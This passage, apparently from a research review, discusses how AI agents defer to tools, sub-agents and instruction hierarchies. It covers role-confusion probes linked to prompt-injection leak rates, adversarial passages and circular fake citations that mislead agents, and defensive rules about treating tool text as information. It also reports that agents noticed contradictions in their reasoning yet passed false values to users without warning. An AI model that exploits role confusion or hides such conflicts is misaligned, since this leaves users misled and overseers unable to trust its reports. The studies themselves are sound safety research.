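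The main argument for replacement is that an authority with a better track record than yours is usually right when the two of you disagree, and those are the only cases where giving your own reasons some weight can change your answer. For example, an agent that always followed the 95% tool would get 95 of 100 questions right. If it kept its own answer in a random half of the 23 disagreements, it would get about 87 or 88 right.

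An agent that could choose well when to overrule the tool would do better. If it did so in only four disagreements and was right in three of them, its score would rise to 97. Defenders of replacement answer that anyone who can reliably spot an authority's mistakes is not its inferior on those questions. This answer preserves the principle but makes it less useful, because the agent must use its own reasons to work out which questions those are.

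New evidence causes a similar problem. If an agent has read a local notice that a better-informed source has never seen, it shouldn't just copy the source's view. Adam Elga suggests believing what the source would believe if it had the notice too. That works only if the agent can judge how the notice would change the source's view. The agent must also avoid counting evidence twice, as it would if it used census data to adjust a population estimate already based on that data.

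A standard example against replacement is a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. Bayes' rule explains why the patient should refuse. Suppose the doctor is right 999 times in 1,000, but before hearing the advice the patient would have given this dose a one-in-a-million chance of being right. After hearing it, the patient should still think the odds are about a thousand to one against the dose. Zagzebski replies that the patient has reason to stop treating the doctor as an authority on this point. That seems right, but the reason comes from the patient's own knowledge about pills, which the doctor's opinion was supposed to replace.

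For yes-or-no questions, the two views often recommend the same answer with different confidence. The agent should side with the 95% tool whether or not its own answer matches, but it should be about 99% confident when the answers match and 83% confident when they don't. Replacement gives 95% in both cases. Over 100 questions, an agent that also does its own work would end up with the same answers, but it would know which 23 to check, and those include four of the tool's five mistakes. The extra work is worth doing before deleting a customer's files, but probably not when sorting a list of towns.

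The dispute now includes AI. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI system can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that the categories "scientific instrument" and "expert" can overlap. The calculations above depend on how accurate the source is on each subject, so neither label affects them.

Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* against letting an AI system's output replace a user's own reasons. Users may assume that an accurate system has already considered everything they know. They may come to depend on systems that shape what they read, which makes errors harder to notice. And if the system gives no reasons, users give up their own without getting any in return. The last objection applies more to an image classifier than to a sub-agent, which can explain its findings if the agent asks.

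Lange recommends deferring to a recognised AI authority by default, with four exceptions:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but when no exception applies, the user ends up with the system's answer, as on the preemption view. The difference is that the user has to keep watching for exceptions. Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for such deference, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

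### When a report can replace the agent's own computation

An agent loses no accuracy by adopting a source's probability if it reflects the source on that question. Its own work would then change nothing. If it must choose between the source's probabilities and its own unaided ones, total trust is enough, as with Alice. In practice, an agent can simply use a report in place of its own computation when four conditions hold:

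- it has evidence of how accurate the source is on this kind of question;
- the source is accurate enough for what is at stake, and usually right when the two disagree;
- the agent knows nothing relevant that the source has left out;
- nothing suggests that this particular report is faulty or comes from somewhere else.

An interpreter running a short calculation normally meets all four. The council's figure of 61,000 does not, so if the agent has to use that figure, it should carry forward its doubts about the page rather than treat the number as certain.

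A sub-agent's report that the boundaries did not change may meet the conditions if such reports have been reliable in similar searches. If the main agent has seen a news story about a merger, the report no longer meets them, however reliable earlier reports were. The main agent should send the story to the sub-agent and ask it to search again.

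## How language models tell their own text from other text

An agent can weigh each source properly only if it can tell the sources apart. Developers try to make this possible with role tags and published rules for how models should treat the text under each tag. The rules are fairly clear, but models track the tags much less closely than the rules require.

### Who may give orders

In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI uses the name "Chain of Command" for its ranking of instructions from itself, developers and users. Researchers call such a ranking an instruction hierarchy.

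In the 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI has the model apply the ranking in stages. The model first gathers all the candidate instructions, which come from the Spec and from plain, unquoted text in system, developer and user messages. It then drops any candidate that conflicts with a higher-ranking one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. Tool outputs, images and quoted text become candidates only if an instruction with authority makes them so. If a user asks an agent to fill in a council's form according to the notes printed on it, the agent should follow the notes. If the agent comes across the same notes during a search, it doesn't have to follow them, though it can still use any figures they contain.

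OpenAI also tells models not to let their own earlier messages influence how they interpret higher-ranking principles. If an agent wrote earlier that a ban on contacting council staff did not cover email, it should go back to the ban itself rather than treat that interpretation as a precedent.

The 2025 version has no role for another agent or a copy, so a sub-agent's report has the authority of whichever role the scaffold assigns it. The report has no authority in a tool message, but it would have a user's authority as ordinary text in a user message. This could happen because OpenAI describes the user role as partly "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Developers can avoid the problem by marking such data as untrusted text inside the message.

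OpenAI's revision of October 2026 kept most of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Manipulation by third parties is now a separate risk category, whereas the older version treated it as one way a model could end up with the wrong goal. A new note also says that models should not get around a restriction by delegating, so an agent that may not contact the council may not have a copy do it.

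The revision also has a new section called "Consider context carefully". According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), it covers earlier conversations, saved memories, files and tool results. A model should weigh the usefulness of this material against the risk that it is outdated or that the model has misread it, and should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction at the same level or above. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when the bank details on a bill have changed. The agent has to do more than rank commands here, because the new account number is a claim it has reason to doubt and paying the wrong account is expensive.

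The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains a similar rule, although Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. Claude should treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs as information. Another AI agent can direct Claude if it is acting as a user or operator (Anthropic's word for a business that builds on Claude), and being a copy of Claude does not give it that role. If an agent without the authority to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved.

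According to the constitution, channels that only Claude can write to are usually more secure than channels that operators or users can write to. How secure they are depends on how easily others could influence them and on whether Claude can inspect them. Claude should never assume that any channel is fully secure.

In OpenAI's design, the nearest thing to such a channel is the hidden reasoning that some of its models produce before they answer. OpenAI does not show this text to users or developers, except perhaps in summary. Developers can supply invented "assistant" messages, but the 2025 Spec does not list hidden reasoning among what they can send. Outsiders should therefore find an agent's reasoning harder to forge than its past answers.

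An agent with exclusive write access to a notes file can be sure that it wrote the notes, but not that they are accurate. If it copies the figure of 61,000 into the file from the council's website, the figure is still as doubtful as it was on the website.

All these rules describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec. The rules can work only if a model distinguishes between text from different sources.

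### Reading the model's own classification

A model's behavior is poor evidence of whether it registers roles. Suppose a web page contains a command to send the user's files to a stranger, and the agent ignores it. Ye and colleagues point out two possible reasons. The model may have registered the page as tool output, in which case it would ignore any command there, however worded. Or it may have learned in training that requests for private files are a common trick, in which case an unfamiliar trick might still work. Earlier studies that moved instructions from one role to another had a similar ambiguity. The output often stayed the same, which could mean that the model missed the change of role or that it registered the change but didn't act on it.

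Ye and colleagues therefore looked at the model's internal activity. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token it reads. A linear classifier, or probe, converts weighted sums of these numbers into probabilities. If a probe can predict a property of the text from the hidden states, they contain information about that property.

Training a probe for roles on ordinary conversations would fail, because each tag comes with its own style of writing. Text under the user tag reads like a request, and text under the reasoning tag reads like someone working through a problem. The probe might learn to recognise the style and reveal nothing about the tags.

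So Ye and colleagues took 1,250 passages for each model from large collections of general text that had nothing to do with chat. They wrapped every passage in each of five tags in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Since the words were identical under all five, only the tag could tell the probe which role it was looking at. They trained one probe per layer and mostly report results from the middle layers. For a token t with hidden state h, the main measure is

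CoTness(t) = P(reasoning role | h)

where CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a model's written reasoning. The other roles have matching measures, such as "Userness" and "Toolness".

The first test of the probes on real dialogue used a two-turn conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% on CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's answers. The probes had evidently learned something from web text that carries over to conversation.

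Ye and colleagues next removed all the tags. The reasoning still scored 83%, although a probe that had learned to detect only tags should have had nothing to detect. Finally, they put the whole conversation under user tags, and the reasoning again scored 85%, with only 2% on Userness. The model's internal state was almost the same whether the tags marked the passage correctly, wrongly or not at all.

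Ye and colleagues found the same pattern beyond the one gardening conversation in one small model, which alone would be weak evidence for a general claim. When they put text written like a user's message inside tool tags, several models still represented it mostly as user text. They use "style" to mean a range of cues besides the tag, including where the text appears in the context.

A model can therefore trust outside text that resembles its reasoning as if it were the model's own. The probes' measurements, taken before the agent wrote anything, also predicted how often attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. This is a correlation, and a well-written imitation might both confuse the probe and persuade the model in some other way.

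Ye and colleagues could train their probes only because tags change the model's hidden states when the text gives no hint of its role. Their conclusion that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations, is therefore too strong. A linear probe may also miss traces of the tag that the model stores in some other form. A more cautious reading is that the model relies on the tag when the style is neutral and on the style when the two conflict. If so, an agent should have little trouble recognising a bare table of census counts as tool output. A long report in which a copy thinks aloud would be harder to recognise, because its style is the agent's own.

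Newer models may do better. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score so well on the commonly used tests of robustness that the tests no longer distinguish between them. But Ye and colleagues point out that human testers have achieved success rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect scores on such tests. This is what one would expect if the models had learned to recognise familiar tricks but still did not track roles. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an automated attacker that improves through self-play, to find the vulnerabilities that remain.

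### The same mistake under two names

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested how closely models check text they take for their own by placing the same error in two positions. In the external condition, the error is in the user's message and the model writes a reply. In the internal condition, the error is at the start of the model's own answer, as though the model had just written it, and the model continues from there.

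In the simplest example, a user's message gave the answer to 1 + 1 as 3, and a model replied that this was wrong, gave the answer as 2 and explained addition. When the model's own answer began by giving 3, the model ended its turn without correcting the mistake. Its reply to the user shows that it could do the sum, so inability cannot explain the difference.

Tsui measures the gap with a ratio:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an internal error ÷ accuracy after an external error)

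Accuracy here means the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite the error. A model that recovers from 80% of external errors and 28% of internal ones has a blind spot of 65%, and so does one that recovers from 20% and 7%. The blind spot measures the share of a model's error-correcting ability that it fails to apply to its own errors and, by design, not the size of that ability.

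The errors came from three sets of problems of increasing difficulty. The first has 286 trivial tasks, each with an obviously wrong answer. The second has 1,313 school mathematics problems with worked solutions in which another model had inserted a faulty step. The third has 448 harder mathematics problems with real mistakes that language models made when solving them. Across 14 open-source models that do not produce separate reasoning before they answer, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It averaged 62.8% on tasks outside mathematics, such as logical deduction and keeping track of objects. Few commercial models let a tester write the opening of their answers, but two of Anthropic's did, and their blind spots were smaller, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

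When Tsui appended the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot fell by 89.3% on average, which would reduce one of 64.5% to about 7%. Accuracy more than doubled. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These words contain no information about the problem, so the models must already have had what they needed to correct the error.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Words that signal a correction are almost absent from the examples used to turn a raw model into an assistant, and in several widely used collections the median example contains none. In two collections of text generated by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. People who write model answers usually submit only a clean final version, so the training examples rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. When Tsui fine-tuned on just 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections, the blind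 spot shrank by 76.0%. This fits the explanation but does not quite prove it, since extra practice could fix a weakness that had another cause.

### Errors the model made itself

Tsui planted most of the errors in these tests because when a model leaves its own mistake uncorrected, nobody can tell whether it overlooked the error or lacked the knowledge to see it. If the model can correct a planted error when it appears in a user's message, it has that knowledge.

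But the effect is much smaller for mistakes a model makes itself, which are mostly the ones that matter to an agent. Tsui collected errors in mathematics and factual recall that models had made and not corrected, then showed each model the same errors as if they came from a user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

That range is the share of a model's uncorrected mistakes that it finds when only the label changes, at best about one in nine. It is not comparable with the 64.5% blind spot score, whose formula does not apply here because the sample contains only errors that had already escaped correction once. The model might have found some of the remaining errors under other conditions, but many are probably due to things it does not know, and relabelling cannot help with those.

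The results for planted errors apply when a scaffold presents someone else's faulty text as the model's own. The model is then likely to let through many errors it would otherwise have caught. Natural errors are the agent's own mistakes, and showing it the work again under another name will usually not reveal them.

### Authorship or position

The two test conditions differ in the error's position as well as its attributed author. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new turn with the whole message in front of it, whereas when the error is in the model's own answer, the model continues from the middle of a turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot vary author and position separately, and limits the conclusions to "conversational role" without claiming that the models react to authorship itself.

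Position alone could affect how a model treats a piece of text. People expect to comment on a proposed answer they have just been handed, but to finish a sentence they are halfway through. Language models learn from text written by people, and in most of that text a confident statement is followed by something consistent with it.

Tsui did find a trace of the difference inside seven- to eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Subtracting the average hidden state after an external error from the average after an internal one gives a direction in the space of hidden states. This direction was similar across all the sets of problems, which suggests that it does not depend on what the error was about. Shifting the model's hidden state along it during generation caused the model to correct internal errors. But the direction comes from the same pair of conditions, so it has the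 same ambiguity. "Wait" also worked in a nearly independent way, so even fully explaining this direction would leave part of the blind spot unexplained.

The two explanations have different consequences for an agent. Suppose an agent mistakenly decides to divide Marrowby's total growth by ten, makes three tool calls and then looks back at that step. If attribution causes the blind spot, the agent still fails to scrutinize the step because the step is still marked as its own. If position causes it, the agent is most likely to miss the error while writing the step, and the break at each tool call gives it another chance to notice. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by placing the error in one of the model's finished answers and then starting a new turn.

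Tsui's results also seem to conflict with those of Ye and colleagues, but the two may be compatible. The tags made almost no difference in the gardening conversation, whereas changing the role headers in Self-Correction Bench greatly changed the model's behaviour. A short statement that the answer is 3 could come from anyone, so the model can use only the tag and the position to identify its source. The gardening text was unmistakably in the style of a model thinking, so the tag added little. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, and the studies measured different things, one an internal classification and the other a final answer.

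### Models that reason before answering

Most current agents run on reasoning models, and the 64.5% figure does not apply to them. Their training includes a lot of backtracking. When Tsui gave several of them an internal error, the most frequent first word of their continuation was a correction marker such as "Wait". The other models backtracked only when someone inserted the word for them, and inserting it narrowed the gap between the two kinds of model.

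A model that starts with "Wait" won't necessarily find the error. Reasoning models have also mostly practiced doubting reasoning they are still in the middle of, whereas an agent also relies on finished-looking text that counts as its own, such as a summary left by an earlier instance. A reasoning model may not doubt a confident one-line summary as readily as its own last paragraph. For a long-running agent, whether it does would matter more than any result about school mathematics.

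### When a scaffold gets the label wrong

In Tsui's internal condition, the planted error was text that someone else wrote but that the scaffold, in effect, labelled as the model's. Any scaffold that puts a sub-agent's findings or a retrieved document in an "assistant" message does the same thing, and the model may then miss errors that it would have caught in a user's message.

The opposite mislabelling causes a different problem. Suppose that, after compaction, the scaffold gives the successor its predecessor's summary as a user message. Tsui's results suggest that the successor may be more likely to notice a wrong growth rate in it. But under OpenAI's ranking, unquoted text in a user message also has a user's authority. If the predecessor wrote "delete the old files next" in the summary as a reminder to itself, the successor may read it as an order from the user. A scaffold can avoid this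 trade-off by presenting the summary as quoted material and stating who wrote it, although the work of Ye and colleagues suggests that the model may not consistently take that statement into account.

Models adopt the same output more often when a tool delivers it, so labeling text as external does not always make them more careful. For example, a model is more likely to correct a wrong sum in a user's message than in a calculator's output.

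Copies are a difficult case for both lines of research because a copy writes the way the agent does. The agent may therefore treat a copy's report as its own reasoning, even when the report is tagged as tool output. This can happen without an attacker. Careful labelling solves at most part of the problem, because models also tend to prefer their own work when they judge it against others'. It would help if sub-agents returned findings with their sources, such as two counts and the address of a page, instead of an account of their reasoning. Such a report looks less like the agent's own reasoning and gives the agent something to check.

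The agent's sense of which text is its own is therefore a poor guide to what needs checking. It can rework a step such as the formula for Marrowby's growth no matter who wrote it, but only if it stops to do so, and the success of a single "Wait" suggests that models often don't stop.

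## What agents do when a tool returns something false

A tool usually returns an error message when it crashes, but it gives no sign of trouble when it returns a wrong number. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of language models working with a broken calculator, calls most tool failures "silent" for this reason. The misprint in Marrowby's census count would be a silent failure, because the council's page would look normal.

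Researchers test how agents handle false tool outputs by altering what a tool returns before the agent reads it, then checking whether the false content appears in the final answer.

### Planting errors in three tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* with 14 models and three tools: a web search, a sub-agent and a code executor.

The search task had 418 factual questions. Agents wrote their own queries, and another model rewrote the results to support a wrong answer that the researchers had chosen in advance. Most of the analysis concerns plausible errors, which in the search task were real values that used to be right or are easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz as Germany's current chancellor. Yang and colleagues also tried answers taken from unrelated questions, such as "11" for the chancellor, and made-up answers,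 such as "Teslan Fengrave".

In the sub-agent task, agents had to summarise research papers and novels. They received only a five-sentence summary of each document, with one main claim replaced by a false one. For example, the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, replaced attention with convolution.

On 300 arithmetic problems, the code executor ran the agent's code correctly and then multiplied every number in the output by a fixed factor. Plausible errors left the result between half and twice its true size and, in half of the problems, also reversed its sign.

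The adoption rate is how often an agent that received the false content used it in its final answer. A high rate proves little by itself, since agents call tools to learn what they don't know. The override rate is the adoption rate on items the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages for plausible errors.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Range across models | Override rate |
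| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 41.1–83.4% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 22.5–61.4% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 4.9–60.4% | 33.5% |

No model resisted all three tools. Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of the false code outputs but 67.7% of the false search results.

Cruder errors fooled the agents less often. They gave answers like "11" for the chancellor in 12.6% of runs. When the code executor's results were between two and a hundred times too large or too small, agents still reported 24.5% of them. They were much better at spotting a wrong sign than a wrong size. With plausible errors, they adopted 56.3% of results with the correct sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign.

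Errors also compound. Six models had to look up a fact with one tool and then calculate with it using another. Their accuracy was over 98% when both tools worked, and between 20% and 26% when both returned plausible errors.

In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues gave 90 of the search questions to Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. These stronger models adopted 49% to 59% of the plausible errors and had override rates of 33% to 40%. The estimates are rough (the 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%), and newer models have since been released.

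### The same number from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the same kinds of false content in a user's message or under a "Context" heading, with no tool to call. For search results and summaries, the source made little difference. Models adopted 75.4% of the false search results from the tool and 77.4% from the user, for example. With arithmetic, they adopted false results much more often from the code executor (40.2%) than from the user (1.8%) or the context (3.8%).

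Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because an interpreter's arithmetic deserves more trust than a number a user mentions. But the models could evidently do these sums, since they worked out the answer themselves when the wrong number came from the user. When it came from the tool, they often didn't work out the answer, or did but didn't use it.

The conditions differed in more than the source, however. In the tool condition, the prompt told the model to use the tool to solve the problem. The other conditions had no tool, so the model had to do the sum or copy the number. Part of the gap may therefore come from the model following the developer's instructions rather than trusting the interpreter.

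Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, studied a simpler version of this problem, with tools switched off in every condition. They took cases where using a tool had led a model away from a correct and confident answer, extracted one misleading clue from each, and put the same clue into differently worded prompts. On average across three models, the clue changed the answer in 49.8% of cases when the prompt framed it as tool output, 44.1% when framed as context and 69.2% when framed as reflection. Adding a warning that limited the tool's authority lowered the rate for tool output to 19.1%. The rates would be lower on ordinary questions, since the study used only cases where a model had already gone wrong. But the results don't support the idea that an agent is safer if it treats outside text as its own reasoning.

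Zhao and colleagues also found that a correct tool output can lead a model to a wrong answer. One multiple-choice question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. The model was initially 99% confident in the correct option, which was that both 98,770 and an equivalent formula were right. The interpreter confirmed that the two were equal, but the model then switched to the option that listed only the number.

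### Noticing without telling

Yang and colleagues found many signs that agents had noticed something odd even when they adopted a false return. For example, nearly every model called the code executor more often when the executor returned false output, as if trying again.

The written reasoning, which Yang and colleagues could read in full for two Qwen models, is more direct evidence. When the larger model adopted a plausible error from the code executor, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 166 of 173 runs, but its answer included a warning to the user in only 12. The smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of 355 such runs and the correct value in 259, but its answers never included a warning. The "conflict" label also covered remarks about rounding or formatting, but that does not easily explain the runs in which the model wrote down the correct value and then reported another.

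OpenAI's and Google's models provided only summaries of their reasoning. The two GPT models mentioned conflicts in just 4% and 14% of the code runs that had a summary. They may have noticed fewer conflicts, or the summaries may have left them out.

Across all models and all kinds of error in search and code, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user. Most of the warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and without that model, the figure is 1.5%.

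Yang and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden states of three open models, taken just after the code executor's first return. They used only runs in which the model went on to accept the returned number, whether it was true or false. Given one true and one false return at random, the probes would tell which was which at least 99.3% of the time.

This doesn't mean that the models identified which returns were false. A probe can find information that a model never uses, and it may have detected something simpler than falsehood. For instance, the sum of two numbers with three decimal places normally has at most three decimal places, but multiplying it by an arbitrary factor can add many more. The probes covered only arithmetic, so we don't know whether a false search result leaves a similar trace.

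Research on outdated facts has found the same gap between reasoning and answer. In *BlindToChange* (2026), Wallat and colleagues gave models statements that contradicted what the models remembered. The models considered whether a fact had changed almost only when it had, but this rarely affected their final answers.

A model that writes down the right value and then reports the wrong one may trust the interpreter more than its own answer. It may also take the developer's instruction to use the tool as an instruction to report the tool's result, even if it doesn't believe that result. Obedience cannot be the whole explanation, because models still adopted 31.2% of false code outputs when the prompt told them to compare the output with their own knowledge and answer on that basis.

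### When some of the evidence is honest

Agents look much more robust in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. The study started with runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on and let the agent continue from there. Across 3,175 altered runs with three models, agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of those the researchers judged.

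The result was milder mainly because every later tool call returned unaltered results, so an agent that kept searching would soon find the truth. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the tools returned the same falsehood every time the agent asked. The ICML study also used only questions that the agent had already answered correctly. Some of its alterations removed evidence or replaced it with something obviously irrelevant, and agents often noticed these, but they usually missed evidence that was fluent and wrong.

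In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested agents on data analysis tasks in which a tool was wrong either once or repeatedly. Ordinary retries helped when the tool was wrong once, but when it was wrong repeatedly, agents sometimes adopted the false answer even after checking it.

Most recoveries were silent too. In 54.8% of the judged runs in the ICML study, or about five in every eight recoveries, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that earlier evidence was wrong. This is less serious than passing on an error without comment, but neither the user nor a later instance that reads only the result learns that the tool is faulty.

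Models also differed a lot. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%.

Tools' own errors seem to do less damage than planted ones. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to answer questions about images. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer before a tool gave it wrong output. The agent abandoned its answer in 43 of those cases (13.9%). It could still look at the image, whereas an agent given falsified search results has only its memory to check them against.

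A deliberate deceiver can mislead an agent by controlling only part of what it reads. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents judge whether claims were true, using ten retrieved passages. Without interference, agents gave a wrong verdict 7.9% of the time, excluding cases where they declined to answer. This rose to 40.2% with one false passage, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. In a later test with five false passages, five newer models averaged 42.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate at 26.3%.

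Passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled agents more than any other style, including formal passages full of citations. Agents also rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") as when it was confident, although this finding rests on only about 15 claims of each kind per model. If it replicates, agents may be more likely to reject a sub-agent's true claims when the sub-agent honestly reports its doubts.

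Some attacks tried to waste the agent's effort instead of changing its beliefs. Zhan and colleagues planted fake papers that cited one another in a circle, and the newer models followed the citations into these loops in 72.7% of runs. Sonnet 4.6, the hardest to persuade, still entered 58% of them. So an agent can be fairly careful about what it believes and still let a tool's output determine what it does next.

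### Whether the agents should have known better

In the search task, agents often lacked good reason to reject what the tools returned, so "overreliance" is often the wrong word for this behaviour. The prompt gave the date as April 2026, later than anything in the models' training data, and about a third of the questions had answers that change quickly. If a search result names a different chancellor from the one in the training data, it is reasonable to infer that the training data is out of date. Agents were appropriately more likely to adopt false answers about fast-changing facts (76.6%) than about facts that never change (59.7%).

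An agent might also find several apparently unrelated sites agreeing on a false answer, with none contradicting it. Each search returned up to five results. The researchers used a model to rewrite every result that bore on the answer, then removed any that still showed the true answer. They kept the websites' original domains and altered the results of later searches in the same way.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure of a yes-or-no fact, and three websites that are each right 90% of the time contradict its answer. If the sites' errors are independent, then by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of the agent's answer fall from 9:1 to 1:81, so it should change its mind. Real websites copy from each other, which weakens the case, but the agent could not tell that the results it saw had all passed through one editor.

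*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that whether an agent should believe retrieved text or the model's memory depends partly on how often retrieved text is right in the agent's setting. Search results are usually right in ordinary use. With unaltered results, the six models in the tests of remedies answered 94.2% of the questions correctly. Believing the results worked well there and failed only because the experiment made the results false. Other tests penalise the opposite behaviour. Soni's *ToolFailBench*, for example, counts calling a tool and then ignoring its result as a failure.

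The override rate is also a weak measure of irrationality because it covers only questions that, in hindsight, the model gets right, and the agent doesn't know when it is facing one. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gets 93% of the arithmetic problems right by itself. If an interpreter is right 99.9% of the time, it will be right in nearly 99% of their disagreements, so the model should normally defer to the interpreter.

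The sub-agent results are open to the same objection, because the agents never saw the documents. In one extension of the experiment, they used a reading report to answer four-choice questions about a long text, and they adopted 94.7% of the false claims. The override rate was 91.9%, but they scored only 40% without the report. Guessing would give 25%, so many of the answers they gave up were probably lucky guesses. The override rate was 18.8% for well-known papers that the models could have learned about in training.

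Other mistakes by agents are harder to excuse. "11" cannot be the chancellor of Germany, no matter how many search results return it. An agent can also tell without exact arithmetic that the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5 is positive, since both numbers are greater than one. Yet GPT-OSS-120B accepted every false logarithm in the plausible set, including the negative ones. When a result looks that odd, an agent can test the tool. Here, a program that printed 1 would have exposed the fault, because the executor would have returned the factor corrupting its output.

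The override rate for facts that never change was in between, at 53.9%. Without searching, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered results. Outdated knowledge cannot explain these cases, though a sensible reader might still hesitate when several sites agree.

Even if all these objections are right, the failure to warn users is still a problem. An agent may reasonably decide that the interpreter is probably right and its own sum is probably wrong. But if it has noticed the disagreement, it knows something the user doesn't, and it could tell them in one sentence.

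### What the remedies cost

Distrusting every tool would make good tools less useful, so Yang and colleagues measured both how often six models answered correctly when the tools worked and how often they adopted plausible errors. They tried three additions to the prompt. One told the model to compare tool results with what it already knew, another to follow up any conflict with a different query or calculation, and the third to disclose conflicts to the user. Each table cell gives accuracy when tool results were correct, then how often the model adopted false results.

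| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

Comparing worked best for search and summaries, but it reduced accuracy when the results were correct. Qwen3-30B lost much more than the average, with its accuracy on correct search results falling from 90.7% to 71.5%. Verifying caused almost no loss of accuracy. Its benefit was modest, but the experiment gave it little chance to work, because a second search returned more false results and a second request to the sub-agent returned the same summary. It should help more where the next source is accurate.

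Reliability labels had little effect. When every search result carried a reliability of 0.10 and the prompt told the model to consider it, adoption was 71.5%, compared with 73.7% for a label of 0.95. With the words "low" and "high" as labels, adoption was 70.3% and 74.9%. This is also hard to defend as rational, because a model that treated 0.10 as a 10% chance of being right should have relied on its own memory far more often. Yang and colleagues attached the labels only to false returns, so the effect of a "low" label on the use of correct results is unknown.

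Further training didn't help much either. The most consistent method showed models pairs of responses to a false return and trained them to prefer the one that resisted it. This lowered adoption in all three models tested, at best from 83.1% to 78.4%, while accuracy with correct returns fell from 92.8% to 91.1%. Training on examples that included successful resistance raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption from 68.8% to 78.6% and lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 85.6%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers largely preserved accuracy but lowered adoption in only one model. These were small training runs, some with only a few hundred examples, so a developer with more data might do better.

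Yang and colleagues also tried steering the model by shifting its hidden states as it wrote, along the average difference between its states after false and true code outputs. On 100 problems, mild steering cut the rate at which Qwen3-30B adopted false outputs from 58% to 45%, with no loss of accuracy when the tool worked. Full-strength steering cut the rate to 3%, but the model then answered only 10% of problems correctly with a working tool. For Gemma 4 31B, even mild steering reduced accuracy on false returns from 17% to 7%, since a model that rejects a wrong number may still not find the right one.

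The defences that Zhan and colleagues tried against deceptive passages were more effective, but they impaired agents' ordinary work much more. Filtering out suspicious text and telling agents to scrutinise tool outputs cut the success rate of these attacks from 41% to between 14% and 22%, but also cut the share of tasks that agents completed with honest inputs from 83% to between 48% and 58%.

In a small test, requiring an agent to check tool results worked better than making the checks optional. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) altered tool results on some of 31 mathematics problems, which reduced accuracy from 100% to 72.4%. Requiring the agent to reflect on the results restored accuracy to 100%. Optional checks helped only when the model chose to use them.

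A scaffold can also do the checking. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents tools that broke in various ways. Agents mostly admitted failure when a tool refused outright, but when the data was incomplete, they stated a wrong answer as fact in up to 38% of runs. Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that compared the agent's work with the tools' structured outputs and flagged errors for the agent to correct. Wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct recoveries rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

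## Whether agents can learn when to trust a tool

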